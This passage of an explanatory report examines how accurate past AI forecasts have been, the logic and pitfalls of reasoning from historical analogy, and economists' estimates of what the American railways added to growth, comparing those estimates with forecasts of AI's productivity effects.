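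Some more recent forecasts have overestimated progress, and others have underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since asked a panel of experts for regular predictions. The table lists two of the panel's forecasts and four earlier ones. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems, and the 80% time horizon is METR's measure with the success rate set at 80% instead of 50%.

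| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Reached in July 2025 | Too low |
| Expert panel: 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro | 2026 | 33% | Too low |
| Expert panel: best 80% time horizon | End of 2026 | Nearly at the forecast level by May 2026 | Probably too low |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
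| *AI 2027*: leading company's revenue of $18 billion a year | 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Stuart Russell: self-driving cars cover 90% of US miles | 2025 or 2030 | Humans still drove nearly all of them in 2025 | Too high for 2025 |

Six forecasts are too few to establish a rate, and the ones people remember may not be typical. But they contradict the idea that everyone involved with AI exaggerates what it will do in the short run. The experts on the panel had watched several years of rapid progress and still expected less than half the programming score that AI systems later reached.

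Forecasts of more distant events can't be scored yet, but forecasters have revised them. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023. Their median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's median dates for general AI started much earlier than the researchers' and were pushed back during 2025. Neither change shows who was right, but a 13-year shift in a single year suggests that the researchers' original answers were not very firm.

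The wording of the question affected the answers even more than the year it was asked. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is almost the same question, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than with the other wording. An error of judgment that large could hide nearly any bias toward optimism or pessimism.

### Who makes the predictions

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people already optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field. This effect is stronger for researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match humans across most kinds of work, because someone who thought AGI impossible would be unlikely to study it. Researchers' published predictions would then be earlier, on average, than those of equally well-informed people chosen at random.

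Sceptics may also be less likely to publish a forecast, because people who think human-level AI is impossible, or so remote that any date would be a guess, have little reason to give one. To see how the two effects combine, suppose that half of all well-informed people expect human-level AI in 30 years and half expect it in 70, for an average of 50. If the optimists are three times as likely to become AI researchers, the average within the field is 40. If half of the sceptical researchers then decline to give a date, the average published forecast is about 36. The average falls even though everyone is equally well informed and every forecast is honest.

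In a collection of past predictions, AI Impacts found that the median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI researchers were more optimistic than other people, although the samples were small. The statements made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others, so most came from the groups most strongly selected for optimism. AI Impacts concludes that the published forecasts are probably too early by something like decades.

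Another possible reason that AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner is that they understand it better, and AI Impacts accepts that this is hard to rule out. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists came closer than the superforecasters on the Mathematical Olympiad, so lowering the specialists' figure to correct for their presumed optimism would have made it less accurate. This result doesn't show that the specialists are also right about human-level AI, but it is a reason not to adjust every expert forecast by the same number of years.

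### Capability and economic effect

People may have underestimated what AI would be able to do while overestimating how much it would change the economy, which would reconcile much of this record. This pattern would follow from Digitopoly's account of friction, since a model can improve in months while a hospital or a bank takes years to reorganise its work.

There is fairly good evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI test scores since 2022. Most of the table's forecasts of test results were too low, as were the 2022 tournament's forecasts for three other tests. On the coding test, however, *AI 2027* and an ordinary forecasting survey both overestimated the score. The pattern is also recent, since Simon's generation badly overestimated capability, and test scores measure only a narrow kind of capability.

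The best-known forecast of economic effect fits the hypothesis. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals have continued to train and hire radiologists. Russell's estimate for self-driving cars fits less clearly, because the cars had to become capable before they could replace drivers, and either step may have caused the delay.

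By contrast, *AI 2027* and the same survey both underestimated revenue. But revenue measures spending, and customers may pay for a tool long before it makes them more productive. A company might also buy AI because its competitors have, which is one mechanism behind hype.

The hypothesis is therefore plausible for particular jobs and mostly untested for the economy as a whole. Wise found that people predict effects less accurately than inventions, but not whether they expected too much or too little. To test the hypothesis properly, someone would have to ask the same people in the same year to forecast both test scores and productivity, then compare the forecasts with the results. Test scores arrive within a year or two, but Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most about 0.7% over ten years can't be checked until 2034.

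## How an argument from historical analogy works

People now often estimate AI's long-run economic effects by comparing it to a past technology. They argue that AI shares certain features with electricity or the railways, and so will have similar effects. Philosophers have studied what makes such an argument strong or weak, and psychologists have studied why people so often use weak ones.

### The form of the argument

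An argument from analogy has a source case, which is the known case one reasons from, and a target case, the unknown case one reasons to. In outline, it runs:

1. The source case had features A and B, and outcome C followed.
2. The target case has features A and B.
3. So expect outcome C in the target case.

Electricity was useful in many industries, factories had to reorganise to get the most from it, and its largest productivity gains came late. AI is also useful in many industries and also seems to require firms to reorganise, so by analogy its largest gains should come late too. Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because AI may differ from electricity in some way that brings the gains sooner.

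The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lays out analogical arguments in a table that the philosopher Mary Hesse used in 1966. Each row pairs a feature of the source case with the corresponding feature of the target case. In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes had sorted such features into known similarities (the positive analogy), known differences (the negative analogy) and features whose presence in the target is still unknown (the neutral analogy).

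| | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Useful in many industries | Useful in many industries |
| Known similarity | Factories had to reorganise | Firms seem to have to reorganise |
| Known difference | Needed new wiring and motors in each building | Runs over computers and connections most firms already have |
| Undecided | Largest gains came late | ? |

Hesse called the resemblances across the table horizontal relations and the connections down each column vertical relations. In the electricity column, the proposed vertical relation is that the gains came late because factories had to reorganise. If this is false, even many similarities between electricity and AI give no reason to expect AI's gains to be delayed.

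Counting similarities can lead to absurd conclusions, as the philosopher Peter Achinstein showed with swans and lines. If swan X is the same colour as Y, and Y the same colour as Z, then X is the same colour as Z. The same rule holds for lines of equal length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of equal length do, because the shared rule has nothing to do with gathering in groups.

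Hesse therefore required that the vertical relations be causal, and that no known difference between the two cases remove a feature essential to those relations. Physicists once developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a fluid. The amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when physicists discovered that heat doesn't behave this way.

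Her causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and its crooked path. He predicted that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal, although he knew of no causal connection between that property and the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his argument as plausible anyway. But Franklin went on to propose a test, writing "Let the experiment be made". A forecaster who predicts AI's effect on the economy in 2045 cannot run an experiment, and so depends much more on knowing why the outcome followed in the source case.

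### Which cases come to mind

People can often recognise a shared causal structure when someone shows it to them, but they rarely think of the right case unaided. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) describes earlier experiments by Gick and Holyoak about a tumour that doctors can't operate on. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of people find this on their own. About 30% found it after reading a story in which soldiers converged on a fort, and about 75% did when the experimenters hinted that the story might be relevant. Many people therefore remembered the story and could have used it, but didn't think to.

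Gentner and colleagues had people read a large set of stories, then later showed them new ones and asked them to write down any earlier story that came to mind. Some of the new stories had similar characters and objects to an old one, while others had different characters but the same causal plot. People mostly recalled stories with similar characters and objects. But when they rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to another, they gave higher ratings to pairs with the same causal plot.

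Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary reasoning. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) replies with a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino that used popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue persuasively in a situation analogous to one in a film. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Gentner adds that surface resemblance is often a fair guide, because things that look alike tend to work alike, and that experts get better at recalling cases with the same structure.

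The same weakness probably affects comparisons between technologies. Data centres going up across the countryside may remind people of railway building, but they can't tell from the resemblance whether investors will lose money. That depends on how the builders borrowed and how soon customers will pay.

### Four questions

Hesse's conditions and the experiments on memory suggest four questions to ask of any historical analogy:

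1. Is the source case itself well understood? If historians disagree about how much electricity raised productivity, or when, then a forecaster can't simply copy the outcome.
2. Did the shared feature cause the outcome? Electricity's gains may have come late because factories had to reorganise, or because power was expensive at first. Only a cause that AI shares would support the forecast.
3. Which known difference would break the link? The speed at which firms can obtain AI matters if the delay came from installing equipment, but much less if it came from retraining managers.
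4. How many other cases would have served as well? If another technology fits just as closely and had the opposite outcome, the argument loses most of its force.

A forecaster can attach rough probabilities to the answers. Suppose she is 80% sure that historians have the outcome right. If they do, she is 60% sure that the shared feature caused it, and if it did, 60% sure that no difference breaks the link. The chance that the analogy passes all three tests is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 29%. Suppose also that passing would guarantee the analogy's conclusion, and that she would otherwise give the conclusion a 30% chance. Her new estimate should be 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.3, or about 50%. The analogy should raise her estimate substantially, but by much less than if she assumed that history simply repeats itself. If an equally good case points the other way, she should move back towards 30%.

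### Hindsight and forgotten failures

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how an event turned out to think that outcome was more likely than it seemed beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) reports the classic experiments. In one, students in Jerusalem read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four outcomes. One group of 20 read only the account. Four other groups of 20 read the same account with a last sentence stating how the war had ended, and each was given a different ending.

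| Outcome | Probability with no ending given | Probability when told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, which gave him 24 such comparisons. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In a second group of students who read about the war, those told that the British won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas won.

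Giving an outcome a higher probability after hearing that it happened isn't necessarily a mistake, since people can learn from it. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that mountain fighting favours the defender more than they had thought. Fischhoff accepts this, but in a further experiment he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still gave it too high a probability, which is harder to justify.

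Replications of this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The two failures report their results in nearly identical words and may share data. Researchers have also found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and labour disputes, so the effect is probably real, but its size in tasks like Fischhoff's is uncertain.

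Hindsight bias makes the vertical relation in an analogy seem stronger than it was. A reader who knows that electricity transformed industry will see its early features as leading naturally to that result, and will expect a new technology with the same features to have the same result. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who see the past as unsurprising may face many surprises in the future.

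Survivorship bias arises when people study only the successes because the failures have disappeared from view. The fault is in the sample of cases, so it can mislead even someone who judges each case perfectly. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make an existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the forces that won and playing down those that lost.

Suppose that 40 promising technologies disappointed people for ten years, and that 8 of them went on to transform the economy while the other 32 failed. A technology with a slow start then had only a 20% chance of success. But a history of transformative technologies covers only the 8 that succeeded, so its readers may conclude that a slow start predicts success. Anyone who answers doubts about AI by pointing out that electricity also disappointed at first is making this mistake, unless they have also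 counted the disappointing technologies that never recovered.

### Choosing the analogy to fit the conclusion

A person can also decide what to believe about AI and then look for a past technology that supports the belief. An investor who wants shareholders to be patient might cite electricity, while one betting that share prices will fall might cite a railway mania. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that people who use analogies in foreign policy are typically reasoning towards a conclusion they already want.

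In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that leaders use analogies to work out what to do, and not merely to justify what they have decided. He examines the American decisions to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. According to a reader's review, the book covers the February decision to bomb North Vietnam and the July decision to send ground troops. Supporters of both decisions relied most on the Korean War, in which American troops had helped to repel North Korea's invasion of the South. George Ball, an adviser who opposed escalation, compared Vietnam with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, and correctly predicted disaster.

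Each man's analogy matched his advice, but the match doesn't show which came first. Remembering Dien Bien Phu may have led Ball to oppose the war, or he may have thought of it because he already opposed the war. The advisers' use of Korea is better evidence that analogies shaped their advice. They filled gaps in their knowledge of Vietnam with facts from the earlier war, which they would have had little reason to do if the comparison were only for show. They also kept to the analogy as evidence mounted against it. Khong's study therefore suggests that an analogy can mislead people who sincerely rely on it, and it counts against the view that people always choose analogies to justify decisions they have already made.

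One way to tell whether someone relies on an analogy or chose it to fit a conclusion is to ask what would change their mind. If new research showed that electricity had raised productivity at once, someone who relied on that comparison would expect faster gains from AI, while someone who had already decided the gains would be slow would probably switch to another technology.

### The reference class problem

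Using many past cases instead of one doesn't remove the difficulty, because the forecaster has to decide which cases belong together. AI is a member of at least three reference classes that lead to different forecasts:

| Reference class | Other members | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Large productivity gains, perhaps after a long delay |
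| Automation of human labour | Power looms, automatic telephone exchanges | Some occupations shrink while others grow |
| Financial booms | Railway shares in the 1840s, internet shares in the 1990s | Investment and share prices fall sharply |

All three forecasts could come true, since a technology can ruin its early investors, displace some workers and still enrich the economy. But they conflict on particular questions. A forecaster predicting data-centre spending five years from now would expect growth if she thought of AI as a general-purpose technology, but might expect a collapse if she thought of it as a financial boom. AI belongs to both classes, so she can't choose between these predictions by classifying it.

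She might try a narrower class that combines all three descriptions. That would fit AI better but leave her with very few cases. If 2 out of 5 past cases had some outcome, the rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. With 40 out of 100 cases, the rate is the same and the interval runs from about 30% to 50%. A broader class therefore gives a more precise rate, but that rate may not apply to AI. Narrowing the class to a single case would leave her with an ordinary analogy.

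Analysts of nuclear weapons face the same shortage. War on the Rocks (2017) counts at most 13 occasions when a new nuclear power emerged. It argues that with so few cases, the choice of analogy inevitably drives the conclusion, and that analysts choose based on their own experience and expertise. An economic historian and a stock market analyst might likewise place AI in different classes without either making a factual error. To choose between the classes, they would need to know which features of AI will cause the outcome they want to predict.

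### "AI is the new electricity"

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) argue in *AI is (not) the new* that people who compare AI with the printing press or electricity convey that AI is important but rarely say which property the two share. Someone who calls AI a new printing press may mean that it spreads text widely, that it weakens established authorities or that it changes culture quickly. Each meaning would call for a different policy.

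Qadri and colleagues propose that anyone comparing two technologies in this way should specify the site, logic and mechanism of each. The site is the human activity where the technology acts, the logic is the principle by which it works there, and the mechanism is the physical or computational means. For example, a library catalogue and a language model share a site because people use both to find information. The catalogue's logic is to point readers to a source, whereas the model's is to generate a likely answer from patterns in its training text. A search engine shares the catalogue's logic but uses a different mechanism.

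A technology's structural consequences follow from how it works, while its contingent consequences depend on what people and institutions do. The printing press could produce thousands of identical copies wherever anyone used it, but it helped to split the Catholic Church only because translators put texts into everyday languages and local princes protected the reformers.

Andrew Ng gave a talk in 2017 called "Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity". The paper mentions this comparison only in passing, but its scheme is easy to apply:

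| | Electricity in a factory | AI in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Driving machines | Writing, analysis and programming |
| Logic | Supply uniform power that any suitable machine can use | Generate a likely answer from patterns in past examples |
| Mechanism | Generators, wires and motors | Trained neural networks running in data centres |

AI and electricity differ in every row of the table, but a customer can buy either one from a central supplier and pay for the amount used. This similarity supports the inference that small firms will be able to use AI without building their own, but not that AI will be as dependable as electricity. Current from any power station will turn the same motor, but an AI model's answer may be wrong, so a firm may have to pay someone to check it, a cost that electricity didn't have.

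The distinction between structural and contingent consequences also matters for timing. If electricity's gains came late because owners waited for old factories to wear out, the delay depended on the age of the buildings and the cost of replacing them. An office adopting AI faces different costs, so a forecaster would have no reason to expect its gains to take the same number of years.

The scheme is useful for finding gaps in an argument, but nobody has shown that it improves forecasts. *AI is (not) the new* is a workshop paper that argues from examples and contains no experiment. It covers AI's effects on culture and knowledge, so applying the scheme to productivity goes beyond its original purpose. The paper also acknowledges that people can dispute which consequences are structural, such as whether AI systems are opaque by nature or because developers have chosen not to publish their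 training data or invest enough in ways to inspect the models.

### Why forecasters still use analogies

Advanced AI has no past instances, so forecasters can't avoid comparing it with something else. Someone who rejects every historical parallel and expects AI to affect the economy about as much as earlier office software did is still drawing an analogy, with office software as the source case. Stating the comparison at least lets other people criticise it. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright, for instance, warned readers not to take their own comparison between computers and electricity too literally. Several independent analogies that support the same conclusion make a stronger case than one, which is why some forecasters compare them systematically.

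An analogy can be useful even if it barely changes the probability of a hypothesis. Charles Darwin wrote that the analogy with animal and plant breeding made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree". That was enough to justify checking whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts, and he thought it did. Similarly, a comparison with electricity could prompt an economist to look for signs that firms are reorganising around AI, without showing that they will.

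*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and is much harder to detect. Hatz replies that many of the works don't depend on a close similarity, because they borrow concepts for describing rivalry between states, look for policies that failed, or use past proposals to show that governments have seriously considered radical measures. The review included only works that used the analogy to make recommendations, so it can't show how often the analogy misleads people.

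One of the failed policies is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The author concludes that rivals are unlikely to consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. The physical differences between uranium and computer chips do little to weaken this inference, because it depends on how governments react to a permanent disadvantage. It could be much weaker if the stakes for rivals in AI differ from those the Soviet Union faced.

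## How much the railways contributed to growth

Forecasting AI's effects from the railways requires knowing what the railways did. Economists have studied the American case closely, but their estimates of how much output the country would have lost without railways in 1890 range from about 3% to about 27%. The estimates use much the same freight rates, so most of the disagreement comes from assumptions about the rest of the economy. Estimates of what AI will add to output require similar assumptions.

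### Fogel's social savings

Until the 1960s, many historians thought that the United States could hardly have grown as it did without railways. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as trains, but by 1889 trains carried five times as much as boats. Cities and states with good rail connections boomed. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), the economic historian Robert Fogel objected that this evidence showed only that the railways and the economy had grown together.

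Fogel also argued that people can adopt a technology everywhere without gaining much from it. Suppose a Chicago merchant makes 9 cents on each bushel of wheat, and sending a bushel to market costs 2 cents less by rail than by boat. Switching to rail raises his profit by 22%, so he and all his competitors will switch. But the country saves only about $3.3 million a year, or 0.03% of its output in 1890.

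To measure what the railways were worth, Fogel introduced social savings, the extra cost of doing without a technology what people did with it:

$$S=(P_0-P_1)\,Q_1$$

Here $P_1$ is the price with the technology, $P_0$ the price without it, and $Q_1$ the quantity people bought once they had it.

In a hypothetical valley with an income of $100,000 a year, farmers send 1,000 tons of grain to port by rail at $2 a ton. The next best route, a canal, would cost $5 a ton. Sending the grain by canal would cost $5,000 instead of $2,000, so the social saving from the railway is $3,000, or 3% of the valley's income.

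That figure is too high, because at $5 a ton the farmers would ship less. If they shipped only 400 tons, they would lose $3 on each, or $1,200 in all. They would lose less than $3 a ton on the other 600, because they would rather not ship those tons than pay the extra $3. If that loss averaged $1.50 a ton, the total loss would be $2,100. Fogel therefore treated social savings as an upper limit. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) reports that Fogel later calculated that his figure for farm products would fall by 28% if shipments responded plausibly to price.

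The railways' estimated contribution also depends on the alternative they are compared with. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail. If wagons had been the only alternative, Fogel calculated, the saving on long-distance farm trade would have exceeded a third of national output. But all the main Midwestern grain and meat markets were on navigable water, as were most of the eastern and southern cities they supplied, and freight rates per mile were even lower by boat than by rail. Fogel planned to add the costs of longer routes, spoilage, slower journeys and canals that closed for five months of the year. Even so, his preliminary estimate of the saving was only about 1% of national income.

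In his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Fogel added the shorter trips between farms and nearby markets, where the alternative was often a wagon. To allow for some adaptation, he used detailed maps to work out routes for 37 more canals, 5,000 miles in all, that would have been worth digging without railways. He also assumed that farmers would have abandoned land too far from water. Later economists usually give his result as 2.7% of output. When he roughly extended his calculation to all freight, without allowing for adaptation, he got a limit of 4.7%. He concluded that the railways had not been decisive for American growth.

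Paul David, who later compared computers with electricity, replied in 1969 that cheap transport also lets other industries expand. If their unit costs fall as they grow, the benefits might be ten times the social savings. Leunig calls this a very strong claim, since David named no such industries, but suggests mail order as one. By 1897 Sears had a 786-page catalogue, and it could operate on that scale only because it could ship goods quickly all over the country.

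### Market access and the price of farmland

Fogel added up transport costs. In a paper that shares its title with his book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) looked instead at farmland values. They couldn't simply compare counties with and without railways, because a new line can help farmers hundreds of miles away by connecting them to another city, and it can hurt a river town whose merchants used to have the local trade to themselves.

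They therefore gave every county a score for market access, which measures how many customers it can reach and how cheaply. In a lecture, Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, gave a simplified formula:

$$MA_c\approx\sum_{d\neq c}\tau_{cd}^{-\theta}L_d$$

$L_d$ is the population of another county, and $\tau_{cd}$ is the cost of goods delivered there divided by their cost at the place of origin. The exponent θ sets how quickly trade shrinks as transport gets dearer. With θ at 3.05, goods worth $38.70 a ton, and freight rates per ton-mile of 23.1 cents by wagon and 0.63 cents by rail, a city of 100,000 people adds this much to a county's score:

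| Distance to the city | By wagon | By rail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 24,000 | 95,000 |
| 300 miles | 4,000 | 86,000 |

These figures leave out loading charges, but they show why railways mattered most to places far from water, where producers who relied on wagons could hardly sell goods in a city 300 miles away.

Farmland rose more in value between 1870 and 1890 in counties where market access grew faster. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 60%, and that more canals or better country roads could have prevented little of the loss.

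The 60% fall in farmland values amounts to a yearly loss of 3.2% of output, close to Fogel's 2.7%. The 60% and 3.2% figures are consistent if income from farmland was about 5% of output. Donaldson and Hornbeck therefore reached nearly the same total as Fogel, though they disagreed with him about canals. They also shared his assumption that any extra activity in the rest of the economy is worth exactly what it costs. If that is true and workers can move wherever wages are best, the gains from a railway end up in the price of land, because land can't move.

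### When expansion is worth more than it costs

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) dropped the assumption that markets are perfectly efficient in *Growth Off the Rails*. In a perfectly efficient market, a firm expands until its last dollar of materials, labour and capital produces a dollar's worth of goods, so expanding slightly further adds no net value. Real firms often stop earlier, because they can charge more than their costs or can't borrow enough to grow. In the American manufacturing censuses of 1860 to 1880, spending on these inputs averaged about 80% of revenue across counties.

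Suppose cheaper freight leads a mill in the imaginary valley to expand, buying $8,000 more of inputs and selling $10,000 more of cloth, though it is no better at making cloth than before. The extra $2,000 is a gain to the valley on top of what it saves on transport. Fogel's method would miss this gain because he assumed that $8,000 of inputs would produce only $8,000 worth of goods.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg call this surplus, the value of output minus the cost of inputs, aggregate productivity. Total factor productivity, by contrast, is the ratio of output to inputs. BFI's *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* gives an example that Hornbeck uses with students. Amy works for one minute and produces 11 minutes' worth of goods, while Sally works for five hours and produces six hours' worth. Amy's ratio is much higher, but her employer gains only 10 minutes' worth of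 goods, while Sally's gains 60.

Between 1860 and 1880, a county whose market access grew by one standard deviation more than another's had about 20% more growth in its surplus. Nearly all of this extra growth came from using more inputs rather than using them better.

To estimate the national effect, Hornbeck and Rotemberg removed the railways from a model of the 1890 economy. If the total population stayed the same, people and production would crowd into places with good water transport. The lost surplus would be worth 5.5% of output. This doesn't include the direct cost of worse transport, so they added Fogel's 2.7% and got 8.2%, about three times his estimate.

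The loss is much larger if the population can shrink. In their main version, people leave the country, or never come, until real wages for those who remain are as high as they actually were in 1890. The model then needs a population 66% smaller, and the lost surplus is worth 26.7% of output. Most of that follows from three numbers:

$$0.132\times1.11\times1.6\approx0.234$$

The first is the average gap between what inputs produced and what they cost, as a share of revenue. The second is the fall in inputs, in logarithms, equivalent to losing about two-thirds of them. The third is the ratio of all firms' revenue to national output, which is above 1 because firms sell materials to one another. A logarithmic fall of 0.234 is a loss of about 21%. The remaining five or six points arise because production would also shift towards counties with smaller gaps.

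On these figures, the $8 billion invested in the railways returned 48% a year to society, and the railway companies kept only 7% of that return. So a railway could benefit the country even if its shareholders earned less than they had hoped. But the 48% depends on the shrinking population. If the lost surplus were worth 5.5% of output and the other benefits stayed the same, the return would be about 17% a year, and the companies would have kept about a fifth of it.

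### Why the estimates differ tenfold

The estimates can be set out by what each assumes:

| Estimate | What it assumes | Yearly loss without railways, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Other activity is worth what it costs | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | The same, with the loss measured through farmland | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, plus Fogel's 2.7% | Inputs produce more than they cost, and the population stays the same | 8.2% |
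| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The population is 33% smaller | 14% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The population is 51% smaller | 20% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | The population is 66% smaller | 26.7% |

The last three figures cover only the lost surplus. Adding the fall in land values would bring the largest to about 30%.

The 27% depends more on the population assumption than on any other. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the population would have fallen by somewhere between zero and two-thirds. The 33% case removes immigrants and their American-born white children. The 51% case assumes that people would respond to the loss of the railways about as strongly as Americans responded within ten years to changes in market access inside the country. The largest figure also calls for caution because most of the missing millions would have lived and worked somewhere else, so part of the American loss would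 have been a gain for other countries.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg measured it in manufacturing and applied it to farming too. If farms had no gap, the 26.7% estimate would fall to 16.5%, and if there were no gaps anywhere, it would be zero. Any costs the census missed would make the gap look larger than it was. The published 99% confidence interval, 24.67% to 26.87%, is narrow because it accounts for chance variation in the county data but not for these uncertainties.

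Some omissions work in the other direction. Hornbeck and Rotemberg left out any new inventions, better management or benefits of city life that the railways brought. In the version with a fixed population, real wages fall by a third without the railways, because workers crowd onto less land and pay more for goods. Judged by living standards, that is a very large effect, even though 8.2% looks modest.

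All these estimates are for a single year in a single country. If productivity grew at 2.2% a year, the rate Hornbeck and Rotemberg report for manufacturing, the lowest estimate equals little more than one year of growth and the highest about twelve years.

### The same arithmetic applied to AI

Economists use a similar calculation to forecast what AI will add to output. It rests on a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978, known as Hulten's theorem:

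$$\frac{\Delta A}{A}\approx\sum_i\frac{\text{sales}_i}{\text{GDP}}\times\frac{\Delta a_i}{a_i}$$

In an efficient economy, a small improvement in one industry's productivity raises the economy's total factor productivity in proportion to the industry's sales. If an industry with sales worth 10% of GDP becomes 5% more productive, the economy's total factor productivity rises by 0.5%. Social savings follow almost the same rule. Leunig notes that they equal the rise in an industry's total factor productivity multiplied by its share of GDP.

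Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of 0.7% over ten years, which Erdil criticised, applies the theorem to tasks instead of industries. It multiplies the share of tasks that firms would profitably automate, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving in those tasks. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) gives Acemoglu's published results as 0.66% or 0.53%. The lower figure allows for tasks that are harder for AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that most of the evidence on cost savings comes from relatively easy tasks.

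The multiplication is sound, so critics have to question its inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the same theorem and gets about 20% over ten years, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's estimate. It multiplies the 19.9% of tasks that AI could affect by an average productivity gain of 175.1% and by labour's 57% share of costs. Acemoglu counted fewer than a quarter of those tasks. The paper also predicts much larger gains in each task than he did, because it extrapolates from experiments in which better models made workers more productive.

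That 20% is probably too high even if the experiments are right, because the theorem holds only for small changes. If a gain of 175% means that a worker does 2.75 times as much, the cost of doing today's work falls by 64%. With 64%, the calculation gives about 7%. Using 175% means valuing all the additional work at its old cost, much as Fogel valued every ton of rail freight at the canal price.

Another objection, from *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), is that economists rarely estimate directly how quickly the gains shrink as AI spreads to harder tasks and more firms. *AI worsens climate change* found a wide range of estimates of AI's effect on productivity, and its model uses half of Acemoglu's central figure to be cautious. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites the economist Charles Jones, who argues that "weak links", the steps in a process that are hard to improve, limit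 the benefit of automating the others. Acemoglu looked only ten years ahead and, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), was sceptical of longer-term forecasts of what AI might do for research.

The similarity between Acemoglu's method and Fogel's suggests two further doubts, though these are inferences from the formulas and not published findings about AI. The first is that both methods hold quantities fixed. Before the railway came to the imaginary valley, a forecaster would have seen farmers shipping 400 tons by canal and predicted a saving of $3 a ton, or $1,200. The real benefit was $2,100, and Fogel's method, applied afterwards, gave $3,000. The forecaster used the amount of freight shipped before the railway, while Fogel's method used the amount shipped after it. Acemoglu was in the forecaster's position, so his estimate will be too low if people do much more of the work that AI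 makes cheaper, or find new uses for it.

The other doubt is whether markets are efficient. Hulten's theorem, like Fogel's method, assumes that extra activity elsewhere is worth only what it costs. Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped that assumption, and they expect the same mechanism to apply to other widely used technologies. According to Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?*, they also think market distortions are generally larger today than in the railway era. Even with the gap of 1890, a 3% increase in the inputs that firms use would add 0.132 × 0.03 × 1.6, or 0.6% of output, which is nearly as much as Acemoglu's whole estimate.

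But AI may not have that effect. The railways increased the inputs in use by opening up land and drawing in settlers and materials. AI might lower firms' costs and lead them to expand, or it might let them produce the same amount with fewer people. If the laid-off workers stayed idle, or moved to firms where the gap is smaller, the same formula would give a loss.

### What "AI will be like the railways" can mean

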